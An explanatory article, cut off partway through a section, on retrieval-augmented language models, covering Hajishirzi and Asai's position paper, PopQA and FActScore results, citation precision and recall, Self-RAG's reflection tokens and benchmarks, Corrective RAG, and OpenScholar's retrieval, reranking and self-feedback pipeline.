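# Self-RAG, OpenScholar and Hannaneh Hajishirzi's case for language models that retrieve and cite

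## Why did Hajishirzi and her colleagues argue that language models should look things up?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training on a very large body of text sets its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, which hold whatever the model has learned about the world. A parametric language model answers from these numbers alone. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system also searches for text relevant to the question, such as a paragraph of Wikipedia or a passage from a scientific paper, and gives it to the model to answer from. The system can then show that text to the reader as a citation.

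Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has argued for retrieval with a changing group of co-authors since the early 2020s. She holds the university's Torode Family professorship. For years she also led language-model research at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, and co-led its open-source model project, OLMo. In March 2026 GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring her for Mustafa Suleyman's Superintelligence team and that she would keep her university post. Her university page, *Hannaneh Hajishirzi*, also lists the Ai2 job. There she describes retrieval as one of three research goals, a way to develop "a new generation of LMs that address fundamental challenges" in current models. Her group used retrieval in Self-RAG (2023), which trains a model to decide when to search, and OpenScholar (2024), which answers scientific questions with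 citations. Akari Asai, whose doctoral committee Hajishirzi chaired, is first author on both.

### The case against keeping everything in the weights

The argument appears most fully in a position paper that Hajishirzi wrote with six others. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, describe a parametric model as

y = f(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the output and f is the trained model. A retrieval-augmented model is

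y = f(x, z)

where z is text that the system has just looked up. To get z, a fast search component called the retriever goes through a datastore, the searchable collection of documents, and returns the few passages that best match the question. On paper the change is one extra letter. In practice it moves part of the system's knowledge out of the weights and into documents that a person can read, replace or delete, and most of what the paper claims follows from that.

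| Weakness of a parametric model | Remedy claimed for retrieval |
|---|---|
| It makes factual errors, above all about things its training text seldom mentions | The model reads the fact in a passage instead of recalling it |
| Readers struggle to verify its answers, since nothing ties a sentence to a source | The passages behind the answer are there to inspect |
| Developers cannot easily withdraw private or copyrighted text after training | The operator removes the document from the datastore |
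| New facts and new fields call for more training | The operator adds or swaps documents and trains nothing |
| Holding more knowledge takes ever larger models | A smaller model can suffice, because the datastore holds the facts |

Some of these remedies are stronger than others. Deleting a document from the datastore helps only if the model never saw that document in training; otherwise a trace of it may remain in the weights. The saving from a smaller model is partly offset because the model has to read the retrieved text before every answer, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that this can require considerably more computation per answer. The claims about errors and verification are better supported, because researchers had measured both. Hajishirzi co-authored two of the main studies.

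### Rare facts, and when looking them up backfires

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) wanted to know which facts a model retains. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into about 14,000 short questions, using a hand-written template for each of 16 relationships, such as a film's director or a person's city of birth. For each question, they recorded the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how often people discuss it online. The question set, called PopQA, deliberately includes many obscure subjects. The team tested ten models on it without retrieval, ranging in size from 1.3 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-3. They counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer word for word.

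GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly overall. On the 4,000 least popular questions it got 19% right, while a model with 6 billion parameters got 15%, even though GPT-3 is nearly thirty times as large. Accuracy did rise with size on popular subjects, those with more than 10,000 monthly page views. Mallen and colleagues plot those results without giving figures, but their totals imply that GPT-3 correctly answered roughly 41% of the questions outside the least popular 4,000.

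The team then placed the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph in front of each question. With Contriever, a retriever that matches texts by meaning, GPT-3's accuracy rose seven points, and a model of only 2.7 billion parameters with retrieval beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 rarest questions. The seven-point gain was a net result, because retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of the questions but turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped and 14% of the cases where it hurt. In most of the latter, then, a paragraph without the answer misled GPT-3 on a question it had answered correctly unaided. These errors occurred mainly on popular subjects, where the model didn't need retrieval.

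So they tried Adaptive Retrieval, which looked things up only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold tuned for each relationship. The best version, which had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph before answering questions about popular subjects, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. By their counts, a perfect method for deciding when to use Contriever's paragraph would have brought GPT-3 to 51%, so a better test than page views could still improve the results. Self-RAG is one attempt at such a test.

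The percentages come from models that are now several generations old, and the questions are artificial, each asking for a single fact in a fixed form. Mallen and colleagues say they have not established how far the results carry over to questions people naturally ask. The scores matter less than the two patterns: models store rare facts poorly in their weights, and a bad retrieved passage can make their answers worse.

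### Counting the facts in a long answer

A PopQA answer is a few words long. People usually ask chatbots for paragraphs, and a paragraph can be mostly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, with Hajishirzi as last author, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, which makes marking whole sentences right or wrong rather crude. Their method splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks every one against a chosen source. For a response y,

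score(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it did not decline to answer. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts count equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting those conditions. A survey of a contested scientific question would not.

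The team asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the facts. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, the only one with a search engine, 71.5%. This suggests that retrieval helps, although the three products also differed in other ways. Min and colleagues were surprised that the best score was so low, since PerplexityAI could have got everything right by copying the correct Wikipedia page. In one error, it named a baseball player the International League's pitcher of the year, when Wikipedia has him as pitcher of the week. Its accuracy was also half as high for the most obscure people as for the best-known, so search had not removed the weakness that PopQA exposed.

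PerplexityAI also gave citations, but they appeared on 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those it did not, so readers could not judge a sentence's accuracy by whether it had a citation.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each fact true or false. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each system, though they were less dependable on individual facts. Both versions measure only precision, so a model that writes three safe sentences or declines the hard prompts can score higher than one that writes a full and useful biography. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate alongside the score.

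### What a citation can and cannot establish

PerplexityAI's citations show why the argument for retrieval needs to distinguish factuality, attribution and verifiability, terms that people often use interchangeably. Factuality is whether an answer is true. Attribution is whether the source cited for a statement supports it. Verifiability is how easily a reader can check the answer against its sources.

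A statement can pass on attribution and fail on factuality. PerplexityAI wrongly stated that the 2014 film *Kick* had brought its director "various" awards for a debut. Wikipedia's text supported this, but a table on the site showed only one award. A true statement can also fail on attribution if it links to a page about something else. FActScore strictly measures support, using Wikipedia as a proxy for truth. Verifiability depends partly on how the evidence is presented. A linked website may contain the evidence, but the reader may need an hour to find it. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had systems cite 100-word passages, partly because people can check those more easily.

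The same paper defines the usual measures of attribution, citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of all statements in an answer that are fully supported by their citations, read together. A statement with no citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to the statement they accompany. A citation counts as relevant if the statement is fully supported and the citation either supports it alone, even if other citations do too, or is needed for the others to support it. Gao and colleagues use a second model, trained to decide whether one text implies another, to judge support. Later work on their benchmark, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), adds citation F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low.

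If an answer has ten statements and its citations fully support eight of them, its recall is 8/10, or 0.80. If it has twelve citations, and the three that fail are the only citation for each of the two unsupported statements and an irrelevant one for a supported statement, its precision is 9/12, or 0.75. F1 is then 2 × 0.80 × 0.75 / (0.80 + 0.75), or about 0.77. These scores would be the same even if the cited passages were factually wrong.

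Gao and colleagues also ran the comparison most relevant to the position paper's second claim. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT read five retrieved passages and then wrote a cited answer. In another run, it answered from memory, and the system then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Reading first made little difference to correctness (40.4% against 38.3%) but raised citation recall from 26.7% to 73.6%. Even the better systems, though, left about half of their answers to open-ended "why" and "how" questions without complete support.

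### The obstacles, and a test of one of them

Asai and colleagues knew these results and devoted much of their paper to why retrieval had not already become standard. One difficulty is defining relevance. Retrievers look for passages that share words or meaning with the question, which works when a paragraph contains the answer. A hard reasoning problem may need a text that works through a similar argument on a different subject, and a search by similarity will probably miss it. Heavy reliance on Wikipedia further limits what retrievers can find.

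Another difficulty is that the retriever and the model barely interact. The common method pastes passages into the prompt of a model that was never trained to use them. Such models write sentences the passages do not support, do worse when the passages include irrelevant text, and overlook parts of long inputs. The paper recommends designs that integrate retrieval more closely with the model. RETRO, from 2022, feeds retrieved passages into the network's inner layers. An older design, the kNN language model, blends the model's own next-word probabilities with probabilities drawn from matching text in the datastore. The paper also recommends training the retriever and model together. A third obstacle is that retrieval had little of the mature software available for training parametric models at scale. As the retriever learns, the system must keep recomputing its index of the datastore, and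 a naive search over billions of entries can occupy hundreds of graphics processors.

The most important concession, in the closing statement on impact, is that retrieval "may not completely address issues such as hallucinations", the field's term for fluent but false output. Given PerplexityAI's 71.5%, this understates the problem.

Four months later came a test of the part of the roadmap that concerned datastores. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, assembled 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from eight domains, mostly general web pages, where earlier work had typically used a few billion tokens of Wikipedia. Asai was among the authors; Hajishirzi was not, though they thank her for discussions. They put the top three documents into the prompt, the plain method the position paper wanted to move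 beyond. These are the scores, in per cent, for Llama-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Full datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On the two factual tests, the 7-billion-parameter model with retrieval outperformed a 13-billion one without it, which supports the claim about size. On the two exams, which require reasoning as well as recall, gains were small and the smaller model never caught up with the larger. Shao and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the tasks and a lack of suitable sources, such as textbooks, explain this. They also found that building a datastore takes far less compute than training a model on the same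 text, but they did not work out the total compute needed to answer questions this way. They did not test long answers, so the study provides no evidence about citations.

### What became of the forecast

The position paper calls for retrieval-augmented models to replace parametric ones as the next generation. This is partly a prediction and partly an appeal, and it sets no date for the change. The best account of what followed comes from an interested party, Asai (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, the doctoral thesis that Hajishirzi supervised. The prediction did well as a forecast about use. Asai cites an estimate that by February 2024, 60% of applications built on language models already involved some retrieval, and lists the products that followed: Google's AI Overviews in May 2024, ChatGPT Search that October and OpenAI's Deep Research in February 2025.

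The paper has done much worse as a forecast about design, because the architectures it recommended did not become dominant. Asai notes that RETRO's approach requires developers to change the network and retrain it, and that the kNN design needs a far larger index and, in later studies, struggled with reasoning and open-ended writing. Instead, retrieval spread as a search tool attached to powerful parametric models, with the results pasted into the prompt. Even Self-RAG puts retrieved passages into the input, according to the thesis's classification. Some methods let the model call the search midway through an answer. When Gao and colleagues tried a version of this with ChatGPT in 2023, citation recall fell from 73.6% to 58.3%, but more capable models have since made the approach far more attractive.

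The parametric model therefore stayed in the system, where it reads the search results and still uses the knowledge stored in its parameters. Asai has since widened the aim to "Augmented LMs", which developers design and train to work with other components, including a retriever.

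## How does Self-RAG decide when to retrieve and judge its own sentences?

Mallen and colleagues used page views to decide when to search, which works for little beyond questions about one named subject. In *Self-RAG* (2023), Asai, Wu and colleagues, with Hajishirzi as last author, wanted a more general test. They also wanted to improve on ordinary RAG, which fetches a fixed number of passages whether the user wants a biography or a poem, and doesn't train the model to make its answers follow those passages. They trained a single model that writes the answer and, as it goes, signals when to search and grades what it has read and written.

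### The four reflection tokens

The signals are reflection tokens, special items that the team added to the model's vocabulary. The model predicts them exactly as it predicts words.

| Token | What it depends on | Values | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The prompt and the answer so far | Yes, No, Continue | Whether to search before the next sentence; Continue means keep using the last passage |
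| IsRel | The prompt and one passage | Relevant, Irrelevant | Whether the passage helps with the prompt |
| IsSup | The prompt, the passage and the new sentence | Fully, Partially, No support | Whether the passage backs the sentence's checkable claims |
| IsUse | The prompt and the answer | 1 to 5 | Whether the answer looks helpful, true or not |

None of the four measures factuality; IsSup is a grade for attribution.

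### From search to citation

Self-RAG writes an answer one sentence at a time. Suppose it is about to write the second sentence of a biography.

1. The system compares the probabilities that the model gives to Yes and No for the Retrieve token. It searches if p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) is above a threshold. The usual setting is 0.2, so a search can go ahead even when the model leans towards No.
2. The retriever takes the prompt and the preceding sentence and returns the best-matching passages, five by default. For biographies and short factual questions the team added five more from a web search.
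3. The model reads each passage separately. For each one it predicts IsRel, writes a candidate sentence, and then predicts IsSup and IsUse. Ten passages therefore give ten candidates.
4. The system scores the candidates, keeps the best two and continues from both. When the answer is complete, it returns the version with the highest score, citing the passage behind each sentence.

If the ratio stays below the threshold, the model writes the next sentence from memory. An operator can also set a hard rule, such as discarding every candidate graded "No support".

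The grades can also be useful to readers. When asked about the banker Rory Tapner, the 13-billion-parameter version wrote that he had run the private bank Coutts since 2010. According to the passage it cited, he stepped down in 2015, and the model marked its own sentence as contradictory.

### How the score works

For a candidate sentence y, the score is

f(y) = p(y) + w_rel × s_rel + w_sup × s_sup + w_use × s_use

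where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the sentence, each s is a grade and each w is a weight. The default weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The grades use the model's probabilities for all the values of a token, so an uncertain "Fully" counts for less than a confident one:

s_rel = p(Relevant)

s_sup = p(Fully) + 0.5 × p(Partially)

s_use = −p(1) − 0.5 × p(2) + 0.5 × p(4) + p(5)

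Within each token, the system first rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

In an invented example with two candidates, Candidate A's support grade of 0.80 could come from probabilities of 0.7 for "Fully", 0.2 for "Partially" and 0.1 for "No support".

| Candidate | p(y) | s_rel | s_sup | s_use | Score, default weights | Score, support weight at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
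| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.25 | 1.95 |

Sentence B is more likely and more helpful than A, but its passage barely supports it. A scores higher with the default weights, but setting the support weight to zero puts B ahead.

An operator can change these weights without retraining. When Asai and colleagues raised the support weight, citation precision went up and fluency went down. They suggest that longer, more fluent text tends to contain more claims that its citations do not fully support.

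### Training without reinforcement learning

The team had GPT-4 label the training examples because labelling by hand is expensive. GPT-4 produced 3,831 labels for IsUse, 11,181 for IsSup, roughly 12,600 for Retrieve and 19,317 for IsRel. The team then trained a copy of Llama 2 7B, the critic, to reproduce those labels.

Next they ran the critic over about 146,000 existing prompts and answers. Where the critic predicted that a search would help, the retriever fetched passages and the critic graded them against the sentence in the answer. The team inserted one passage and its grades into the text, preferring a relevant passage that gave at least partial support. If there was none, they inserted a random one with its poor grades, so the training data also includes failed retrievals.

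The final model, called the generator, is a version of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on this annotated text by ordinary next-token prediction. The training loss excluded the retrieved passages, so the model was trained to use them but not to generate them.

Reinforcement learning usually needs separate reward models to score the model's output throughout training. Self-RAG uses a critic to do all the grading beforehand and stores the results as text labels. The generator then trains without the critic, and the team could train it on four graphics processors. The drawback is that the generator learns to imitate the labels and never gets a reward for a search that improves an answer.

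### The results in 2023

The team tested Self-RAG on six tasks. PopQA and TriviaQA consist of short factual questions, and the team used only the PopQA questions about the rarest subjects. In PubHealth, the model judges whether health claims are true, and in ARC-Challenge it answers multiple-choice science questions. The two tasks with long answers were writing biographies, which were scored with FActScore, and answering ambiguous factual questions from ASQA, which Gao and colleagues had used to test ChatGPT's citations. In the table, "Same data, no tokens" is a Llama 2 7B model trained on the same prompts and answers as Self-RAG, but without passages or reflection tokens. It received passages only at test time.

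| Test | Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG 13B | ChatGPT with retrieval | ChatGPT alone | Same data, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 54.9 | 55.8 | 50.8 | 29.3 | 48.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.4 | 69.3 | 65.7 | 74.3 | 57.3 |
| PubHealth | 72.4 | 74.5 | 54.7 | 70.1 | 64.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.3 | 73.1 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 81.2 | 80.2 | – | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| ASQA, exact match | 30.0 | 31.7 | 40.7 | 35.3 | 31.0 |
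| ASQA, citation precision | 66.9 | 70.3 | 65.1 | – | 5.0 |
| ASQA, citation recall | 67.8 | 71.3 | 76.6 | – | 7.5 |

These were strong results for a small open model, but ChatGPT still scored higher on ARC-Challenge, ASQA exact match (whether the answer contains the correct short answers) and citation recall. It also had the best TriviaQA score, though only without retrieval. Adding passages to every prompt lowered its score by almost nine points on TriviaQA and more than fifteen on PubHealth, which is the problem Self-RAG was meant to fix.

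The last column is the most informative because it separates the effect of the method from that of the training data. This matters especially for ASQA, because the training set included 3,897 ASQA examples. The plain model scored slightly higher than Self-RAG 7B on ASQA exact match, so the reflection tokens did not improve correctness there. On biographies the tokens added three points, but retrieval alone had already raised the score of an unmodified Llama 2 7B from 44.5 to 78.0.

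The two models differ sharply in citation precision, with Self-RAG at 66.9 and the plain model at 5.0. Some of that gap is probably due to practice, because Self-RAG attaches passages to sentences as it writes, while the plain model was instructed to cite without having been trained on that instruction. The comparison therefore controls for having seen ASQA questions, but not for having learned to cite.

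The smaller Self-RAG beat the larger one on biographies because it often wrote shorter answers that stuck closely to the passage, which FActScore rewards.

To find out which parts mattered, the team trained versions on 50,000 examples and removed one component at a time. Training without passages, or with passages but no reflection tokens, greatly lowered results on PopQA, PubHealth and a sample of 150 ASQA questions. Always using the top passage, as ordinary RAG does, greatly lowered results on PopQA and ASQA. Leaving the support grade out of the score also lowered ASQA results. Raising the retrieval threshold, so that the model searched less, lowered results slightly on PubHealth and considerably more on PopQA.

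### Can the model grade itself?

GPT-4 produced the original grades, the critic learned to copy GPT-4's grading, and the generator learned to copy the critic's. Asai and colleagues checked the first two steps.

| Token | GPT-4 agreed with the researchers (20 cases each) | Critic agreed with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 95% | 93.8% |
| IsSup | 90% | 93.5% |
| IsRel | 95% | 80.2% |
| IsUse | 80% | 73.5% |

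Self-RAG reports in its main text that the critic's agreement is above 90% for most token types, but this is true of only two of the four. Many of the usefulness errors were between scores of 4 and 5, on which people also disagree. The small samples are a bigger worry, because agreement on 18 of 20 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

Human annotators examined 50 outputs from PopQA and the biographies and found that Self-RAG's relevance and support grades mostly matched their own. When judging whether the answers were plausible and supported, they left out the cases that Self-RAG had already marked as irrelevant or unsupported.

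Two of the published examples show how the grading fails. Asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model named Sam Harris and graded the answer as relevant and fully supported, although the passage was about Harris's essay *Lying*. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, it graded the first sentence correctly. It then used Continue twice and added his birthplace and the presidency of a producers' guild, neither of which was in the passage. Those two sentences have no support grade to warn the reader.

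The ASQA citation scores are a harder test, because a separate model judges whether the citations support the text. Self-RAG 13B favoured the candidates it graded as best supported, yet about 30% of its citations still failed that check. The grades clearly help the model choose among candidates, but they are much less reliable as a guarantee to readers that a citation supports its sentence.

The Retrieve token has a different problem, because its labels depend on the kind of question and not on whether Llama 2 can already answer it. GPT-4 assigned the labels by judging from the prompt whether web documents would help. One example in its instructions marks "What is the capital of France?" as needing retrieval, even though almost any language model can answer that without it.

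*Self-Routing RAG* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a Llama 2 model answered questions with a retrieved passage and with background text it had written itself. Self-RAG's retrieval decisions were 91.7% accurate on a lenient criterion, based only on whether skipping the search did harm. A stricter test measured whether its Retrieve signal could pick out the questions on which the passage was better. It scored 0.497, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues' own method reached only 0.570, so the task is hard for both methods, and Self-RAG was never designed to write background text for itself. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that Self-RAG recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

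### A rival that leaves the model alone

In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) moved the grading from the language model to a separate evaluator with 0.77 billion parameters. The evaluator in their method, corrective RAG, scores each retrieved passage for relevance to the question. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system splits the passages into short strips and keeps the relevant ones. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, the system discards them all and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the relevant strips with web results. Any language model can then write the answer.

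When both methods used Self-RAG's trained 7B model to generate text, corrective RAG beat Self-RAG on PopQA (59.8 against 54.9), PubHealth (75.6 against 72.4) and ARC-Challenge (68.6 against 67.3). It lost on biographies (74.1 against 81.2), which have more sentences to check. Much of its PopQA lead came from web search, since Self-RAG scored 57.9 when it also had web results. Combining the two methods gave the best scores on PopQA (61.8) and biographies (86.2).

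Yan and colleagues also ran Self-RAG's procedure on an ordinary Llama 2 that had never learned the tokens. Its PopQA accuracy was 29.0, far below the 50.5 of plain RAG on the same model. This isn't a fair test of Self-RAG, but it does show that each new language model needs the special training again. Corrective RAG was also faster, at about 0.51 seconds per question against Self-RAG's 0.74, though these rough timings leave out retrieval, including Corrective RAG's web searches.

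The small evaluator also has limits. In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with free components and got 54.4 on PopQA, three points above plain RAG. In nine examples he examined closely, the evaluator seemed mainly to match names between question and passage. It put 88.3% of cases in the uncertain middle category on ARC-Challenge, whose science questions rarely name anyone.

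### Self-RAG as a baseline, and what replaced the tokens

Researchers still compare new methods with Self-RAG, nearly always to show that their own is better, but the original models have held up respectably. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) tested systems on rare facts about people, places and organisations. Self-RAG 7B got 54.2% exactly right, against 37.1% for RECOMP, another 2023 retrieval method, and 13.6% for a Llama 2 chat model of the same size without retrieval. Their own method reached 58.6% with that chat model and no fine-tuning, but it had the newer GPT-4o mini summarise the passages first.

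*Token-Guard* (2026) reports that Self-RAG averaged 51.8 across seven question-answering sets, compared with 28.3 for the base model. The gain was more than 33 points on PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions, but only about six on each of two sets drawn from DROP, which requires reasoning over a text. Scores fell sharply when retrieval became unreliable.

Self-RAG trails newer methods more clearly on questions that require a chain of facts. In *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used three sets of such questions and scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. Self-RAG 13B averaged 64.2. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 60.8 with a single search at the start. When it could search while reasoning, it scored 67.8 with a method called Search-R1 and 70.9 with the researchers' own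 method. They caution that Self-RAG runs on a different and older base model, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of its tokens.

Some recent papers report scores for Self-RAG without running the trained model. In *Replace, Don't Expand* (2025), "Self-RAG" is a set of prompts for GPT-4o. GPT-4o grades the documents, writes an answer, and checks whether the answer follows from the documents and addresses the question. If either check fails, it rewrites the search query and tries again, up to three attempts in total. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) runs its version of Self-RAG on the same Llama 3 model as the other methods it compares, and warns against reading the result as a reproduction.

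Self-RAG requires adding tokens to a model and retraining all of it, which outside developers cannot do with a proprietary model, as Guo and colleagues note. *L-RAG* (2026) cites the need for specially annotated data as another obstacle. Prompting became easier than retraining once general models could follow a written instruction to check their sources. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes the search agents in current software libraries as close to Self-RAG in structure but usually built without special fine-tuning. Hajishirzi's group moved the same way with OpenScholar, which replaces Self-RAG's grades with written comments.

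Researchers still use trained tokens. Wu and colleagues use a new set of them to choose between searching and writing down what the model knows, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still presents Self-RAG as its main example of learned retrieval. But much of the effort to train models to search has shifted to reinforcement learning, a computationally heavy method that Self-RAG had avoided. *Search-R1* (2025) rewards a model for its final answer and leaves it to learn which searches help. With the larger of two models, this method averaged 0.431 on seven question sets, compared with 0.304 for ordinary RAG.

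Self-RAG's premise that the timing of a search matters has held up better than its reflection tokens. Guo and colleagues estimate a reasoning model's uncertainty after each step, partly by asking it how confident it is, and use the estimate to decide when to search. When they ran the same number of searches at random times instead, the score on their hardest set fell from 71.2 to 62.7.

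## How does OpenScholar turn a scientific question into a cited answer?

Self-RAG determines whether a prompt needs a search. Questions about the scientific literature nearly always do, so OpenScholar searches every time. Most of its design concerns which passages to use and how to improve the model's draft. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) described the system in a preprint, *OpenScholar*, again with Hajishirzi as last author, and *Nature* published a later version in February 2026.

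One of the test questions asks for ways to cool the centre-of-mass motion of levitated nanoparticles, which means slowing the jiggling of tiny particles suspended in a trap. Several research groups have tried different methods, so a good answer has to draw on several papers.

### Where the candidates come from

The datastore holds 45 million open-access papers published up to October 2024. The team split each paper's main text into 250-word blocks and attached the paper's title to every block, so that even a passage from the middle of a paper gives some indication of its subject. There are 234 million passages in the preprint's version. Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, gives 236 million for the *Nature* version.

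The preprint's tests used an older datastore that stopped at January 2023, because the team had built its models and most of its benchmark before the newer datastore existed. When the team switched to the newer one, the retriever found many papers from 2023 and 2024 without further training. This supports the position paper's claim that an operator can update such a system by changing its documents, though the team compared only the publication dates of the retrieved papers, not the quality of the answers.

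For the nanoparticle question, the trained retriever picks the 100 closest passages in the datastore. The language model also turns the question into keywords, perhaps "levitated nanoparticle" and "feedback cooling", because Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for papers, handles long questions poorly. For each keyword, Semantic Scholar returns the abstracts of the ten most-cited matching papers. A web search limited to academic sites such as PubMed adds ten more results, with the full text of open-access papers and the abstracts of the rest. These two searches can find papers too new for the datastore and at least the abstracts of paywalled papers. But Asai (2024), in *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, warns that the lack of paywalled text can make answers significantly worse in fields where paywalls are common.

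### Why a slower model reorders them

By this point the system has over a hundred passages, sometimes close to a thousand, and many are of little use because the retriever matches passages to questions only roughly. Before any question arrives, it converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that roughly represents the passage's meaning. It then converts the question into a vector too and looks for the passages with the nearest vectors. This is fast enough for hundreds of millions of passages, but the retriever has to use the same passage vector for every question. A passage about cooling trapped atoms could easily end up near the nanoparticle question.

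The reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it is much more likely to detect that the passage is about atoms. It has to do this separately for every candidate, which is practical for a few hundred passages but not for the whole datastore. Both models are small, with 110 million parameters in the retriever and 340 million in the reranker.

To build the retriever, the team took Contriever, which Mallen and colleagues had used on PopQA, and trained it further on mostly scientific text. To train the reranker, they used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, to write questions from paper abstracts and score the retrieved passages from 1 to 5. They used passages scoring 4 or 5 as good examples and those scoring 1 or 2 as bad ones, and discarded those scoring 3.

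The final list includes at most three passages from any one paper, so a long review can't crowd out the rest. OpenScholar also adds a paper's scaled citation count to its relevance score, which favours established work and presumably disadvantages good papers that are only a few months old. The count doesn't show which papers cite which. Asai and colleagues suggested using those links to improve retrieval, and *SciRAG* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has since presented an open system that does.

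The writing model gets the top ten passages, about 2,500 words in all, or the top five for questions that a single paper can answer.

### Drafting, criticising and revising

The model reads the ten passages together and writes a draft with numbered citations to them. It then writes up to three sentences of feedback on its draft, which can address problems such as poor organisation or a missing topic. In the preprint's example, the model writes that the draft reports results only for question answering, and gives the instruction "Add results from other task types."

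If a comment identifies a gap, the model also writes a search query. The system runs the retrieval pipeline again and adds the new passages to the old ones. The model then revises the answer, taking one comment at a time:

y₀ = G(x, P)

yₖ = G(x, yₖ₋₁, fₖ, P)

Here G is the writing model, x the question, P the passages collected so far, fₖ the comment being addressed and yₖ the answer after that revision. All the comments refer to the first draft. Asking for new comments after every revision would have slowed the system down, and the team found that the original comments usually dealt with separate problems anyway.

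Finally, the same model looks for claims that need a source but lack one, and adds citations from the retrieved passages. Gao and colleagues got poor results when they added citations to answers that a model had written from memory. OpenScholar's model writes its answer with the passages in its input, so this step only has to fill gaps.

The check does not delete unsupported sentences, and the published answer to the nanoparticle question contains some likely examples. OpenScholar-GPT-4o describes three cooling methods, with citations, but ends each description with an uncited drawback, such as the need for precise calibration. These drawbacks may well be true, but a reader who wanted to check them would have to find sources independently. The model can also cite from memory a paper that the system never retrieved. Asai says that the public demo shows such references without a link, which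 at least warns an attentive reader.

Self-RAG's fixed grades allowed more control than OpenScholar's written comments, since nobody can set a threshold on a comment. But unlike a grade, a comment can describe what is missing and prompt a search for it. OpenScholar's model also receives all the passages at once, so it can compare papers within a sentence, whereas Self-RAG worked from one passage at a time.

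### Training a small model on the pipeline's own answers

GPT-4o could run this loop without further training. The team also wanted an open model small enough to run cheaply, but they had little suitable data to train one, because most existing scientific datasets contain questions about a single paper that is given to the model. So they used the pipeline to generate the training data.

The OpenScholar team randomly chose 10,000 papers published after 2017, and Llama 3.1 70B used their abstracts to write questions that might need several papers to answer. The same model then answered the questions with the full OpenScholar pipeline, and the team kept the drafts and comments as well as the final answers.

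Llama 3.1 70B also did the quality control. It compared each final answer with the first draft and kept the one it judged better. About 20% of the time this was the first draft, because repeated revision had made the answer repetitive or edited it too heavily. The model then scored the chosen answer out of five for organisation, and again for factual precision and citation accuracy, and the team dropped any answer that scored below 4.5 on either. A model may score its own work too highly. This matters little when it compares two of its own drafts, but it could have let weak answers pass the 4.5 cutoff.

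Ai2's *AstaBrief-8B* describes a stricter procedure for a successor from October 2026, which also writes cited reports from retrieved excerpts. Seven models supplied pairs of reports on real users' questions. Two models judged each pair, and the developers kept it only if both judges agreed.

The filtered OpenScholar data covered three tasks: answering a question, criticising a draft and revising a draft in response to a comment. The team mixed it with existing data so that half the total was scientific and half general. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting mix of about 130,000 examples to make OpenScholar-8B, partly so that the small model could write better answers without going through the feedback loop.

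### Which parts do the work

Asai and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time to see what each contributed, and tested each version on the 100 computer science questions in ScholarQABench, their own benchmark. They scored correctness mainly against experts' lists of what an answer should contain. The figures are from the preprint.

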